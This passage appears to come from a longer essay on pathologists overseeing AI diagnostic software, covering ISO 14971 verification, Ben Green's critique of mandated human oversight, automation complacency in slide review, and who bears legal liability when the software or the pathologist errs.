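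ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that a risk control is in place and that it works. They can easily verify that an instruction is in the manual. To show that the instruction works, they would have to observe what pathologists do with slides that the software gets wrong, preferably after months of use.

### The criticism of mandated oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. Responsibility for failures can then fall on the person overseeing the algorithm instead of on those who built or chose it.

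Overestimating how well pathologists search unflagged tissue could make a poor diagnostic product look like a large improvement. The weak AI considered earlier misses 15 percent of cancers. A hospital that assumed an h0 of 10 percent would expect the pathologist and AI together to miss about 24 of every 1,000 cancers, far fewer than the pathologist alone. If pathologists in fact stopped searching unflagged tissue, the pair would miss about 159, more than the pathologist alone.

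The FDA's requirement to test pathologists with and without the software gives some protection against this, since a reader study would probably expose so large a failure. It gives less protection if pathologists search carefully during the study but gradually stop doing so at work. Green would require institutions to show in advance that the proposed oversight is likely to work. A laboratory could gather that evidence by planting errors.

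In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that health care cannot depend on clinicians to stay alert for the errors of a system that is usually right. Bainbridge had made the same point about plant operators. The results of Taib and colleagues are consistent with this argument, but those of the Manchester trial are not.

### Why keep a responsible pathologist

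The main reply to these critics is that imperfect review still catches some errors, as it did in the laryngeal and Paige Prostate studies. The criticism is a good reason to distrust claims about the review that aren't backed by measurements, but it doesn't show that the review is worthless.

Making a pathologist responsible for the diagnosis also gives patients a person who must answer for it. A patient whose diagnosis is in doubt can ask for an explanation or another review of the slide, and can complain to a professional body if the work was careless. A software company can answer for its product's overall performance but usually knows nothing about the individual patient.

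However, it is fair to hold pathologists responsible only for what they can check. They can reasonably answer for a cancer diagnosis they sign, but when they approve a ten-year risk score, they can answer only for the choice of patient and slide. The manufacturer and whoever chose the software should remain responsible for the score itself. Pathologists also need enough time to do the work they sign. A hospital that shortens the time per slide because it has bought AI, and then blames the pathologist for a missed focus, is shifting responsibility in the way Green describes.

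### Liability for following or overruling the AI

The law differs between countries, but a court deciding whether a pathologist was negligent will generally ask whether a reasonably competent colleague would have acted the same way. Following the software is unlikely to be a sufficient defence. If a pathologist accepts a false alarm and the patient has his prostate removed, the patient's lawyers can point out that a closer look or an antibody stain would have revealed the mistake. If the software flagged nothing and the pathologist missed a visible cancer, they can cite the software's label, which called for a complete evaluation.

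Overruling the software carries a different risk, because a pathologist who dismisses a correct flag may leave a record that the software marked the cancer and a person rejected it. The pathologist may have had good reasons, since the software also marks harmless tissue, but they will be hard to reconstruct years later without a note made at the time. Ordering a stain for every doubtful flag may be the safest course legally. It costs money but would also catch some cancers that pathologists now dismiss.

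Fear of liability probably reduces dismissed flags more than it reduces omission errors. The harm to patients may be the same, but only a dismissed flag leaves a record that the pathologist disagreed with the software. A pathologist worried about being sued therefore has a stronger reason to investigate a flagged area than to search tissue where the software found nothing.

Manufacturers may be liable too. Many US courts accept that the maker of a prescription product meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, so an instruction to examine the whole slide may protect the manufacturer as well as the patient. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if a manufacturer's defective software harms a patient, its liability to that patient is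 not reduced if someone else, such as a pathologist, also made a mistake.

The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective, and a single missed cancer may not be enough if the manufacturer disclosed that the software misses 2 percent of cancers. A claim against the pathologist could also fail if the focus was so small that competent colleagues would have overlooked it, as the specialists in the Yale test overlooked some of the cancers that the software had missed. A patient with such a cancer might have no successful claim against anyone.
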